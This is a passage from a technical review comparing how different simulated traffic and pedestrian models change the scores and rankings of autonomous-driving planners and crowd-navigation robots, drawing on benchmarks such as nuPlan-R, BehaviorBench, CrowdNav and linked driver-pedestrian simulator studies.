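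Each density has only ten scenes, so one scene can move the average by at most ten points. DTPP must therefore have done worse in at least five of the ten, and CaRL in at least four. Falls of that size are unlikely to come from one or two unusual scenes, but the smaller differences could well. For example, CaRL scored 38 at medium density and 66 at high density in IDM traffic, which makes no sense as an effect of crowding.

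PDM-Closed cannot change lanes at all, yet it still scored about 62 at every density in IDM traffic for driving safely along the wrong lane. DTPP's 73 is thus only 11 points above the score of a planner that never attempts the lane change. PDM-Closed lost 16 points in dense SMART traffic without trying to merge, so part of the other planners' losses probably has nothing to do with merging either. Hagedorn and colleagues note that a safe lane change was often impossible in these scenes. In those cases a good planner should stay in its lane, and a fair score should not depend on it forcing its way in.

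*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, uses the same 30 scenes to test a planner that explicitly counts on influencing others. The planner, BIBeR, starts with 128 possible paths for its own car and five predicted paths for each nearby car. It then updates the cars one at a time, starting with its own, giving more weight to the paths that best fit what the other cars currently seem likely to do. After a few rounds, it may predict that the car behind will brake to let its own car in. If its own car is updated last, it adapts to the others instead, and the scores drop considerably.

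BIBeR's design assumes that other cars will yield, but it keeps checking whether each car's movement matches the adjusted prediction or the original one. If the car behind does not brake, BIBeR gives the adjusted predictions less weight.

SPDM chooses from the same kind of paths as BIBeR but assumes that every other car will hold its speed. SPDM scored 84.1 to BIBeR's 81.2 in IDM traffic, but 63.4 to BIBeR's 70.0 in SMART traffic. A developer who tested only against IDM cars would therefore pick the planner with no model of interaction. SPDM's lead in IDM traffic may mean little, because a single one of the 30 scenes could shift the score by more than those 2.9 points. The safety margins are more informative. The share of runs in which SPDM kept enough time to collision fell from 97% in IDM traffic to 67% in SMART traffic, while BIBeR's fell from 100% to 87%.

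Assuming that other cars hold their speed works well with IDM cars because they change speed only for the vehicle ahead. Distelzweig and colleagues made a second version of BIBeR that first discards any path that would be unsafe under this assumption. It did better than the original in IDM lane changes (84.5 against 81.2) and worse in SMART ones (66.0 against 70.0). They report the filtered version as their main result for IDM traffic and the unfiltered one for SMART traffic. This is open and reasonable for research, but on a real road the car's design can't be selected to match the drivers behind it.

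### Two learned traffic models with opposite results

*nuPlan-R*, which appeared a month after the study by Hagedorn and colleagues, also replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones and re-scores many of the same planners, but most learned planners score higher. On Test14-hard, Diffusion Planner, which imitates human driving, rises from 68.83 to 75.70. In the earlier study, which used SMART traffic, it falls from 68 to 63 on the same set.

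With IDM traffic, the two studies' scores are within 1.4 points of each other for the replayed human and six planners, so the planners and the scoring do not explain the conflict. The scores do differ for Urban Driver, for which *nuPlan-R* used a reimplementation. The conflict must arise when the learned traffic is introduced.

The traffic in *nuPlan-R* comes from a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and gradually removes it to produce a plausible path for each vehicle. It updates the vehicles ten times a second, whereas SMART takes in new input only twice a second. At 10 m/s, a SMART car can travel up to 5 m before it responds to something new. That delay could account for some of the lower scores in SMART traffic.

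A bigger difference is that only some of the vehicles in *nuPlan-R* react. The simulator gives each vehicle an interaction score:

I = w_d exp(−d/d₀) + w_v |Δv| / max|Δv| + w_h (1 − |cos Δθ|)

where d is the distance to the agent, d₀ a distance threshold, Δv the difference in speed, Δθ the difference in heading, and the w's are weights. The k vehicles with the highest scores follow the diffusion model. All others replay the recording. The designers chose this to save computation and to keep the traffic close to real data.

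The last term is largest for a car crossing at a right angle. It is zero for an oncoming car, even though that car matters a great deal when the agent turns left. A car following the agent at the same speed gets a score only from being near. If enough other vehicles score higher, it keeps repeating its recorded motion and can run into a slow agent, as in plain replay.

The next table therefore adds the scores with fully replayed traffic, which Distelzweig and colleagues list for the same set of scenes. The IDM and SMART columns come from Hagedorn and colleagues, and the last column comes from *nuPlan-R*. All figures are rounded.

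| Agent on Test14-hard | Replay | IDM | SMART | Partly replayed, partly diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | – | 69 | 64 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 65 | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 66 | 76 | 72 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 70 | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 76 | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 | 43 | 41 | 46 |

Each planner's score in the last column is within about four points of its score in the first. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner in IDM and SMART traffic but loses to it in replay and in *nuPlan-R*. Based on these scores, the new benchmark ranks planners much as a replay test would.

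The replayed human's score is further evidence of this. It scores 86, which is 22 points higher than in SMART traffic, although its driving is identical. On a set of ordinary scenes, it scores 94 in *nuPlan-R*, the same as with fully replayed traffic on Val14. When the agent's car repeats the recording, most of the other cars do too, and the scene plays out roughly as recorded. A planner that imitates humans gets some of the same benefit because it stays near the human's path. PDM-Closed chooses its own speed, so it meets more vehicles whose movements don't account for its position.

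*nuPlan-R* offers a more favourable explanation, arguing that rule-based planners had benefited from the simple dynamics of IDM cars and that imitators do better among human-like drivers. If its simulated traffic is human-like, testing planners in it should give results similar to testing them against recorded human traffic. The simulated traffic does match recorded traffic far better than IDM traffic does in its distribution of times to collision. Rerunning the planners with different values of k could separate the two explanations. If the imitators' advantage shrank as more vehicles reacted, that advantage would have come from the replayed vehicles.

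Both teams show that their traffic resembles recorded driving more closely than the IDM does, but this does not establish that the traffic responds properly to an agent that drives unlike a human. Until someone settles this, the claims that realistic traffic lowers planners' scores and that it raises learned planners' scores each apply to only one simulator.

### Score terms tied to the recorded path

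*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) offers a different explanation for such shifts. It objects to score terms based on the recorded human, because that human's path becomes harder to follow as traffic reacts more, and suggests that this problem partly explains the results of both Hagedorn and colleagues and *nuPlan-R*.

Its evidence comes from 150 recorded scenes and a list of 25 driving rules. Two of the rules require the agent to stay near the recorded path, one of them within 2.4 m. The researchers compared their own planner with a replay of the human driver. The planner complied with these two rules 10.1 percentage points less often. On 16 rules about safety and traffic law, such as keeping clear of other vehicles and stopping at red lights, the average difference was 0.04 points (95% confidence interval −1.07 to +0.52).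 Compliance fell on several individual safety rules, including staying on the road surface, but rose on others.

With only the 16 rules, the planner lost in 30 scenes and won in 34. When the two path rules were added, it lost in 44 and won in 32. A benchmark that combines such rules into a single score will therefore penalize original driving.

This seems less likely to explain the nuPlan results. The paper's audit finds no path-tied term in nuPlan's closed-loop score, which seems slightly too generous because the progress term depends partly on which human drove the recording. The researchers also used only IDM traffic, so they never observed the shift they set out to explain.

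The replayed human provides a stronger test because it follows the recorded path and covers exactly the recorded distance in any traffic, so no term tied to the recording can lower its score. On Test14-hard, its score fell 5 points when SMART replaced the IDM and rose 17 when diffusion traffic replaced the IDM. Those changes must come from what the other vehicles did. For the planners, the progress term may add slightly to the change in score, because assertive traffic slows an agent down while the recorded human's progress stays the same. But losing progress in dense traffic can also be a real weakness in the planner.

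### Eight kinds of traffic

If switching from one learned simulator to another can reverse a ranking, a single simulator is a poor basis for it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (May 2026) presents BehaviorBench, which runs each planner in eight kinds of traffic: IDM cars, SMART cars, replayed cars, cars trained by self-play, three driving styles (aggressive, normal and cautious), and a mixture of the three.

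In self-play, copies of one policy control every car in the scene, and the policy improves by trial and error. Here, the reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The three styles come from a second network trained with a more detailed reward. At the start of each training run, every car was given ten random settings, such as its speed limit and the penalties for collisions and discomfort. The network received these settings as input, so it learned a range of styles, and the researchers can select any of them by fixing the settings.

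The scenes come from Waymo's recordings in US cities. The Interactive1k set contains the 1,000 scenes that scored highest on features such as crossing paths, close encounters and sharp changes of speed. The benchmark's scoring is stricter than nuPlan's. A run scores zero if the agent causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and how well the agent keeps to its lane.

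The next table gives average scores out of 100 on Interactive1k, leaving out the mixture. "Combined" is a planner that uses PDM-Closed and switches to the self-play policy whenever all of PDM-Closed's proposals fail.

| Planner | Self-play | SMART | IDM | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 20.61 | 15.74 | 15.11 | 11.22 | 7.95 | 5.36 | 12.17 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.23 | 30.44 | 24.11 | 20.76 | 14.02 | 8.42 | 20.68 |
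| SMART | 33.84 | 36.76 | 28.13 | 23.68 | 18.77 | 9.96 | 38.29 |
| Self-play | 59.45 | 47.23 | 45.08 | 46.47 | 42.57 | 40.14 | 37.07 |
| Combined | 73.98 | 62.90 | 57.10 | 53.21 | 46.98 | 39.10 | 52.37 |

PDM-Closed scores about 92 on Val14 and 24 here, both times among IDM cars, so the harder scenes and the stricter score matter at least as much as the type of traffic. SMART, which imitates humans and is used here as a planner, is the only one of the five planners that does best in replayed traffic. This supports the explanation given above for *nuPlan-R*.

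### A planner that knows only its own copies

The self-play planner scores 59.45 among copies of the policy it trained with, 45.08 among IDM cars and 37.07 among replayed ones. The researchers conclude that it has overfitted to its training partners. It learned to drive only among cars that respond exactly as it would.

The scores alone do not quite prove this, because self-play traffic is easier than IDM traffic for all the planners. The IDM, PDM-Closed and SMART planners, which did not train with self-play traffic, each gain between five and six points in it. The self-play planner gains 14, which suggests that it gets an extra eight or nine points from being tested in the traffic it trained with. But its relative gain, 32%, is smaller than the IDM planner's 36%.

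Collisions are better evidence. The researchers saved the policy at intervals during training, up to 100 billion steps of driving summed over all cars, and tested each version in both kinds of traffic. The policy caused almost no collisions among its own copies at any stage. Its collision rate among IDM cars was about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement, so more practice with its own copies evidently did not help. A policy trained with the more detailed reward had the same problem, but worse.

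A policy trained by self-play has no recorded path to copy and no fixed rule to exploit, but if every partner makes the same small adjustment at the same moment, the policy can come to depend on that adjustment. It causes the most collisions with replayed cars, which don't adjust at all. The policy will be wrongly blamed for some of these collisions, since a person would have braked. That objection does not apply to IDM cars, at least when the agent is directly in front of them, because they brake for it.

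One remedy is to make the partners differ. The paper cites GigaFlow, a self-play system in which every car trains with its own random settings, and describes its policies as robust. But GigaFlow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, and its designers had to choose how widely the settings should vary. The cars also share one network, so they differ only as much as their settings do.

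### Why cautious traffic is hard

On Interactive1k, four of the five planners score lowest in cautious traffic, which one would expect to be the easiest. The fifth, the self-play planner, scores lower only in replay. PDM-Closed scores 8.42 among cautious cars and 20.76 among aggressive ones. On a second set of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, all five planners score lowest in cautious traffic.

The main reason is that cautious cars block the agent. They drive slowly, keep long gaps and hold back when the agent approaches. An agent that cannot change lanes gets stuck behind them. At a crossing, the agent and a cautious car may each wait for the other to go. The benchmark gives a run zero if the agent doesn't reach its goal, even if it did nothing dangerous. PDM-Closed reaches its goal far more often in the random scenes than in the interactive ones, and the difference is largest in cautious traffic.

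Collisions are a problem as well as blocking. As a planner, SMART causes noticeably more of them in IDM, cautious and mixed traffic than in other traffic. It learned from recordings in which people mostly kept moving, and it apparently plans as if other cars will do the same. When a car ahead gives way for no reason a human would recognize, SMART can run into it. A test with assertive traffic would miss this assumption.

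The "cautious" cars may be harder mainly because they are so slow. Over eight seconds in the interactive scenes, they ended up on average 14.1 m off the recorded cars' positions, compared with 5.4 m for the "aggressive" cars, whose speed was close to the recorded average. The aggressive style is thus the closest of the three to how people really drove. Measuring the effect of yielding itself would require cars that drive at normal speed but give way more often.

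Even with this reservation, the result means that a developer cannot order traffic from easy to hard by how readily it yields, test at the hard end and assume that the rest will be fine. The combined planner has the highest score in every column of the table except the cautious one, where the self-play policy alone does slightly better.

### Aggressiveness as a setting

*Apollo World* (2026), a technical report by a team at Baidu, which operates robotaxis, describes simulated traffic with adjustable aggression. As with SMART, a network predicts short pieces of movement for each road user. By default, the simulator uses the most probable piece. To make the traffic more aggressive, it can instead draw from several likely pieces and favour those that are faster, sharper and closer to the agent's car. To make the traffic less aggressive, it can favour slower, gentler pieces that stay farther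 away.

In a selection of scenes with dense interaction, collisions with the agent's car occurred in 3.8% of cases at the default setting, 2.1% at the most conservative and 15.6% at the most aggressive. The scenes and the network were the same, so a developer who reports a collision rate without the setting omits something that can change the rate about sevenfold. Switching from default to aggressive added 11.8 percentage points, while switching to conservative removed only 1.7. Baidu computed these rates offline, separately from its simulations with the robotaxis' driving software, so they are better evidence of how much pressure the traffic exerts than of how well that software drives.

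Conservative traffic is the easiest here and the hardest in BehaviorBench. The results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. A car that stops and waits seldom hits anyone, which lowers the collision rate, but it may keep the agent from reaching its goal. A test that counts only collisions will make such traffic look harmless even when it blocks the agent.

In simulations with the robotaxi software, the share of ordinary scenes without a collision rose from 92.3% with replayed traffic to 98.9% with reactive traffic. In a set of recorded traffic conflicts, every scene ended in a collision under replay, and reactive traffic avoided 93.7% of these collisions. *Apollo World* calls this percentage the "repair rate". Many of the repaired collisions were no doubt artefacts of replay, like the rear-end collisions that disappeared in AETHER. But the repair rate also rises when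 simulated drivers avoid collisions that the agent's mistakes would have caused, and it does not distinguish between the two cases.

The training makes such rescues more likely. After learning from recordings, the simulated road users were trained further with a heavy penalty for collisions. Their rate of collisions with the agent's car fell from 0.32% to 0.07%, while their average distance from the recorded paths grew slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78 m. In normal operation, the simulator also checks every move in advance, and if a move would lead to a collision, a separate planner looks for a safer one. This backup can be switched off to measure the network's own responses. When it is on, the traffic contains fewer inattentive drivers, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent relies on other drivers to look out for it.

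## Robots in crowds that may not notice them

Simulated cars usually brake for an agent directly in front of them. Pedestrians are less dependable because someone reading a phone may not notice a delivery robot. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced CrowdNav, a simulator in which researchers can choose whether the crowd notices the robot. In the "visible" setting, pedestrians avoid the robot as they avoid each other. In the "invisible" setting, they avoid only each other. The robot can see the pedestrians in either setting.

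### A rule that splits the avoiding

The pedestrians move by a rule called Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), which the computer scientist Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011. Each pedestrian checks whether it would collide with a neighbour within the next few seconds if both kept their present velocities. If so, it computes u, the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision. It then makes at least half of this change itself and leaves the rest to the neighbour. As a formula, its new velocity v must satisfy

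(v − (v₀ + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

where v₀ is its present velocity and n is a vector of length 1 in the direction of u. Each neighbour adds one such condition, and the pedestrian takes the velocity closest to its preferred one that meets them all.

Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are heading straight for each other and need to move apart sideways at a combined 0.4 m/s. If both follow ORCA, each moves aside at 0.2 m/s and they pass. If the pedestrian ignores the robot, the robot still moves aside at only 0.2 m/s. At the next step it again corrects only half of the remaining conflict, with less time left. That may be enough in an empty square but not in a crowd, where other people limit where the robot can go.

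Chen and colleagues ran 500 test cases in each setting. A robot that followed ORCA reached its goal in 99% of cases when it was visible, but when it was invisible, it succeeded in only 43% and collided in the other 57%. The visible robot also kept an extra 0.1 m away from people, but ORCA rules out collisions by design when everyone follows it, even without this margin.

ORCA's formula assumes that people will give way. A robot that learns by trial and error can come to rely on this too, without anyone intending it. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the robot earns 2 points for each metre of progress and 10 for reaching its goal, and loses 20 for a collision. If it cuts straight across the path of a pedestrian who reacts, the pedestrian steps aside and the robot collects its points for progress. It loses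 none for the pedestrian's detour, so training reinforces the move. The set-up also limits the robot's total intrusion on the space around people, but people who step back help keep that total low. If pedestrians don't react, the same move leads to a collision and the robot loses 20 points, so it has to learn to slow down or pass behind them.

*Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much of the avoiding each agent does. In one of its simulations, a robot crossed a 10 m square containing 20 people. When the robot could sense only 1 m ahead, its median share of the avoiding was about 3%. Its share rose to about 33% when it followed the social force model, which uses simulated forces to repel the robot from people and obstacles and attract it to its goal. Both versions could pass a test that records only whether the robot arrived safely.

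### Training in one crowd and testing in the other

Yao and colleagues trained robots in each of CrowdNav's settings and tested them in both. The simulated area was a 12 m square with 20 pedestrians, and the robot could move at up to 1 m/s. For each setting, they trained three models with different random seeds and tested each model on 250 cases under each of five test seeds. Each success rate in the table is therefore an average over 3,750 runs.

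| Pedestrians in training | Tested with unresponsive pedestrians | Tested with responsive pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive | 96.93% | 99.92% |
| Responsive | 50.48% | 99.07% |

A developer who tested only with responsive pedestrians would see success rates of 99.92% and 99.07% and think the two kinds of training work almost equally well. With unresponsive pedestrians, the success rate of robots trained with responsive ones falls by 49 points. All of their failures are collisions, so none came from hesitating or running out of time. The three models in each group differ by about a point or less, so luck in training cannot explain the result.

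In recorded traffic, many collisions with cars that could not react were wrongly blamed on the agent. That mostly does not explain the failures here, because the robots in the top row completed 97% of the same kind of cases without any help from the pedestrians. When an agent can resolve a conflict alone, an unresponsive counterpart is the stricter test because it reveals whether the agent assumes others will give way, which a responsive counterpart hides by doing so.

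The collision rate of 49.52% does not predict how often a robot would hit people on a real street, because most people would step aside. But some would not, and Yao and colleagues give the example of people using their phones while walking.

They were surprised that robots trained with unresponsive pedestrians also did slightly better among responsive ones. These robots had about 3 collisions in 3,750 runs, compared with about 35 for robots trained with responsive pedestrians. With only three models in each group, this difference is much less certain than the 46-point one. Still, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*. They trained programs for motorway driving and for taking an object from a person's hand, and found that training against a different model of human behaviour sometimes gave better results than training against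 the model used in the test.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, trained a robot among pedestrians replayed from 33.8 hours of first-person walking videos. They trained other robots among pedestrians that react according to one of two models, and tested each robot with all three kinds of pedestrian. The replay-trained robot did best overall and succeeded in 19 of 20 real-world trials. The comparison does not isolate the effect of responsiveness, because the replayed pedestrians also differ from the modelled ones in moving as real people did. The robot also starts near the person who carried the camera and heads for a point on the same route. As in recorded traffic, but not in CrowdNav's invisible setting, the pedestrians' movements therefore already include some of the yielding the robot needs.

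### Freezing and detours

A robot that expects no cooperation can fail by stopping altogether. Chen and colleagues describe a robot that first forecasts where everyone might go and then looks for a free path. In a dense crowd, the forecasts may cover all the available space within a few steps, leaving the robot no path. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in 2010. If the robot can predict each person's position only to within 1.5 m, circles of that radius around 20 people have a total area of 141 m², nearly the 144 m² of the whole CrowdNav square. The circles overlap, so some gaps remain, but few of them will join up into a path.

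One common remedy is to plan the robot's path and everyone else's together, assuming they will all make room for each other. This gets the robot moving again, but it relies on cooperation, and the collisions in the cross-test happened because that cooperation was missing.

Collision rates do not show whether a robot freezes or otherwise fails to reach its goal. In another of Yao and colleagues' tests, the pedestrians ignored the robot and avoided each other by the social force model. A robot that used the same model collided in 6.7% of cases, slightly less often than CrowdNav++ (7.5%), a learned program from *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022). But CrowdNav++ reached its goal in 92% of cases and the social-force robot in only 12%. In 81% of cases, the social-force robot was still under way when the 50-second limit expired. Its average path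 was 41 m long in a square 12 m wide, so it had not been standing still. The crowd apparently kept pushing it away from its goal.

Yao and colleagues' own robot hardly ever timed out, but its caution slowed it down. It estimates how wrong its forecasts may be and keeps clear of the resulting area around each person. In the invisible setting, it took 17.5 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 12.9 for a version without these estimates, and its collision rate was 2.9% instead of 7.3%. The extra time may be worthwhile among people who ignore the robot, but some of it is wasted among people who would have stepped aside. Yao and colleagues report only success and collision rates for the cross-test, so it is impossible to tell from that test how much time is wasted.

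The robot can also avoid the crowd altogether. Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, noticed that nothing in the CrowdNav++ version of the simulator stops the robot from leaving the square. The robot left it in 16.1% of CrowdNav++'s successful runs. When they put walls around the square, counted touching them as a collision and retrained CrowdNav++, its success rate fell from 87.0% to about 74.5%. Their own program, which plans five movements at a time, had left the square in 19.8% of its successful runs, and its success rate fell from 90.6% to 84.7%.

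Yao and colleagues describe no walls in their version of the square. In one case they illustrate, their robot leaves the crowd at the start. Its average path is 24 m long. Some of its 96.93% may therefore come from going around the crowd instead of through it. The robots that collided in half of their runs could have taken a detour too, so their collisions are still failures. But an unresponsive crowd is a strict test of navigation only if the robot has to go through it.

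Real robots behave similarly. *CoopUQ* (2026) attributes timeouts in indoor trials with up to three pedestrians mainly to robots that slowed down or went back and forth when people kept walking near them among furniture.

### The case for replayed pedestrians

Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SocNavBench*, defend the use of unresponsive pedestrians by arguing that a polite robot should not make anyone leave their preferred path. Their benchmark replays people from two public collections of recordings made with no robot present. It has 33 episodes of up to a minute, with 44 pedestrians on average. Biswas and colleagues assume that the recorded paths are the ones these people preferred, so a robot that hits or nearly hits a replayed pedestrian would have disturbed a real one. The benchmark therefore measures the robot's distance to the nearest person and the time until they would collide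 if both kept going.

On this view, a replayed pedestrian represents someone with priority over the robot, and Biswas and colleagues name settings where that is appropriate. For example, a robot carrying hospital laundry should not make a nurse, a patient on a trolley or a wheelchair user change course. Biswas and colleagues also argue that any model of reactive pedestrians would build its own assumptions into the test, such as how fast people walk and how close they let others come.

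Biswas and colleagues admit that the argument fails in a supermarket aisle or hospital corridor with one other person in it. In an aisle 1.5 m wide, a person 0.5 m wide who walks down the middle leaves 0.5 m free on each side, which is too narrow for a robot 0.7 m wide. A real person would readily move over by 20 cm or more, but a replayed one keeps coming, so the robot has to back out of the aisle or be blamed for a collision. They say that making the person move over is good navigation here, and that their metrics do not capture it.

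Biswas and colleagues changed ORCA's formula to make the robot responsible for all of the avoiding instead of half, since replayed pedestrians do none. It still hit people in 8 of the 33 episodes, often because it reacted too late. A learned program called SA-CADRL collided in 14 episodes. Its designers had trained it for encounters in which everyone cooperates, and in the replayed crowds it often stopped and turned away from people but did not get out of their way if they kept coming. A built-in assumption that people will give way would explain this, though Biswas and colleagues suggest another cause, that the program had never encountered such dense crowds.

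The social-force robot did best, succeeding 32 times out of 33. In Yao and colleagues' standard test, a robot of the same type succeeded in 16% of cases and timed out in 63%. The pedestrians ignored the robot in both tests, so responsiveness cannot account for the difference. Differences between versions of the model may have contributed. Another likely cause is that CrowdNav's pedestrians often choose a new goal at random, about once every two seconds, and turn toward it, whereas the people in the recordings mostly had somewhere to go. Test results therefore depend on how predictable the crowd is, even when it doesn't respond to the robot.

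### Crowds in which some people cooperate

In real crowds, only some people make room for a robot. In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this by letting 0, 5 or 10 of CrowdNav's 20 pedestrians avoid the robot. The robot could see only 5 m, and pedestrians could block its view of others. Each program was tested on 250 cases per mixture. The table gives the percentages of successes, collisions and timeouts, in that order.

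| Program | None cooperative | 5 of 20 cooperative | 10 of 20 cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 66.4 / 24.4 / 9.2 | 75.6 / 15.2 / 9.2 | 84.8 / 7.2 / 8.0 |
| Social force | 18.0 / 72.4 / 9.6 | 30.4 / 56.4 / 13.2 | 42.0 / 45.2 / 12.8 |
| DS-RNN (learned) | 51.2 / 42.4 / 6.4 | 56.4 / 36.8 / 6.8 | 70.0 / 21.2 / 8.8 |
| CrowdNav++ (learned) | 82.8 / 10.0 / 7.2 | 84.8 / 7.2 / 8.0 | 89.6 / 5.6 / 4.8 |
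| Shi and colleagues' program | 87.6 / 11.6 / 0.8 | 92.0 / 7.2 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 2.8 / 0.8 |

Every program does better as more people cooperate. Unlike the cautious cars in simulated traffic, a pedestrian who cooperates usually leaves the robot's path clear. ORCA gains 18 points between the first column and the last, while CrowdNav++ gains 7, which suggests that ORCA depends more on people's cooperation.

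For ORCA, nearly all of the gain comes from a drop in collisions from 24.4% to 7.2%. Timeouts hardly change, so having some cooperative people around evidently does not free a robot that is stuck. Shi and colleagues suggest that how far ahead a robot plans is part of the problem. A robot that plans only a step or two ahead fails to foresee problems in time to avoid them, and one that plans far ahead in an unpredictable crowd becomes too cautious to move. Their program uses each person's recent movements to estimate whether they are cooperating, then chooses how many steps to plan. It also keeps the robot a smaller distance from people it classifies as cooperative.

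When nobody cooperates, CrowdNav++ has 25 collisions in 250 cases and the new program has 29, so a test that counted only collisions would slightly favour CrowdNav++. But CrowdNav++ times out 18 times and the new program only twice. The new program is faster, but it also comes too close to people more often, which neither count includes. It is within the safety distance of someone 26% of the time in this crowd, compared with 13% for CrowdNav++. With ten cooperative pedestrians, the figures are 20% and 12%. Some of its success may therefore come from crowding people. Shi and colleagues have not yet published tests that remove one component at a time, so it is unclear how much the program's judgement about cooperation contributes.

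Measuring how much a robot hinders other people requires a second run without it. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (2024) does this by switching off the robot's effect on pedestrians and comparing their paths. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to measure delay, which is the time a pedestrian takes with the robot present minus the time without it. They ran three robots through 312 encounters with each of eight simulated populations, which differ in traits such as haste, caution and readiness to yield. All the pedestrians react to the robot, but in different ways and to different degrees.

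Changing the pedestrian population reversed the ranking of two robots by their own travel time in 8.7% of comparisons, and by average pedestrian delay in 25.8%. Tan and colleagues derived these synthetic populations from a language model's answers on behalf of 600 invented people. The reversal rates also depend on the rule that moves the pedestrians. On a smaller set of encounters, the rate for average delay was 10.5% with ORCA and 35.2% with another rule. But with both rules, the ranking by pedestrian delay was less stable than the ranking by robot travel time.

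One of the three robots pulls aside early and waits for people to pass. It delayed pedestrians by 1.06 seconds on average, compared with 0.65 seconds for a robot that follows ORCA, and it timed out in 13% of runs. When the simulated pedestrians had a deadline to meet, this robot delayed them more, while the other two delayed them less.

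## Human road users facing programmed cars and each other

Simulated pedestrians and drivers respond as their designers think people would, often with little evidence for this. The AETHER team, for example, had to assume how strongly a pedestrian responds to a car that gives way. Measuring such responses requires experiments with people, and in most of these experiments the participant responds to a programmed car.

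### What a programmed car can measure

In the usual experiment, a participant wearing a virtual-reality headset stands at the edge of a simulated road as a car approaches, and steps out when it seems safe. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, examined 31 such studies from 2010 to 2020. The car typically kept a constant speed or slowed down in a pattern the researchers had set in advance. In 22 studies it sometimes yielded and sometimes drove on, in five it yielded every time, and in two it never did.

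This design works well for questions about one person's judgement. The most common question is gap acceptance, or how many seconds away a car must be before someone will cross in front of it. Every participant meets the same car, so researchers can change one thing at a time. Two of the reviewed studies found that people are less willing to cross in front of a slower car when the gap in seconds is the same, probably because the slower car is closer. (Four seconds is 56 m at 50 km/h and 33 m at 30 km/h.) Other studies tested whether people understand lights or messages on the outside of the car that signal it will stop.

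An experiment with a programmed car cannot measure who gives way when both parties can adjust. Suppose 30% of participants step out in front of a programmed car that is four seconds away and never brakes. On a real street, drivers might slow a little on seeing someone at the kerb, pedestrians might take this as an invitation, and 60% might cross first. If drivers sped up instead, the figure could be 10%. A programmed car that does brake has a similar limitation, because it brakes the same way whether the pedestrian strides out, hesitates or waves it on.

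### Two people at one crossing

Linked or "distributed" simulation connects two simulators so that two people, each controlling one road user, can see each other move in real time. *Who goes first?* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used it to study 32 driver-pedestrian pairs at the University of Leeds. The driver sat in a real car cab inside a projection dome that moved with the simulated car. The pedestrian walked in a 9 by 4 m room with the street projected onto its floor and glass walls. The driver saw the pedestrian only as a figure made of pink spheres, controlled by markers on the pedestrian's body. The participants never met, but each knew the other was human.

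The driver drove laps of a road with a 30 mph limit, two zebra crossings and two unmarked crossing places. The pedestrian waited behind a bus stop. When the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds from the crossing, a tone that the driver could not hear told the pedestrian to step up to the kerb and decide whether to cross. The researchers thus controlled how each encounter began and left the rest to the participants. They asked both to imagine being late for an important meeting while still wanting to stay safe, and reminded them that pedestrians have priority at a zebra crossing. Each pair met 40 times, four times for each combination of time gap and crossing type.

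No pair collided in the 1,279 recorded encounters, though in a few the driver had to brake hard or swerve. At zebra crossings, the pedestrian always went first when the gap was 5 seconds or more. At unmarked places, the probability that the pedestrian went first was just over 80% even with a 7-second gap. In the fitted statistical model, each extra second multiplied the odds that the pedestrian went first by about 6.4. Removing the zebra markings had the same effect as shortening the gap by 2.7 seconds.

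Pedestrians started crossing slightly later at zebra crossings than at unmarked places. Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the priority rule conflicted with the pressure to hurry. A driver might slow a little, see the pedestrian hesitate and speed up again, leaving the pedestrian unsure whether it was safe to cross. This exchange cannot happen with a car that follows a fixed braking curve.

After driving, both participants filled in a questionnaire on sensation seeking (the taste for intense and novel experiences) and took a test of social value orientation, in which they divided money between themselves and a stranger. Some designers of automated cars use social value orientation to predict who will yield. In this experiment, the difference between the two people's orientations had no significant effect on who went first. But no participant was strongly selfish or competitive, so the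 sample may have been too uniform to reveal an effect.

Sensation seeking did have a small effect, in an unexpected direction. Pedestrians who scored lower than their driver went first more often, but a ten-point difference in scores was equivalent to at most 0.4 seconds of gap. The researchers suspect that differences in driving speed explain the effect, but their paper contradicts itself about which group of drivers was faster, and speed had no significant effect when they added it to the model.

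The pairs behaved differently from one another, and the personality tests did not capture most of what made them different. After the model accounted for the gap, the markings and the participants' measured traits, about 43% of the remaining variation lay between pairs. A test that uses one average pedestrian model will therefore miss much human variety, and adding a "selfishness" setting may not restore it.

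### Braking as a signal

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, analysed the drivers' movements in the same encounters. At gaps of 3 to 5 seconds, most drivers either hardly slowed or braked at around 3 m/s², with few in between. The next table gives the most common values for each outcome, measured until the pedestrian started to cross or the car passed.

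| Outcome | Average braking | Distance from pedestrian at hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian first, early soft braking | 0.18 m/s² | 72 m |
| Pedestrian first, late hard braking | 2.88 m/s² | 22 m |
| Car first | 0.02 m/s² | 32 m |

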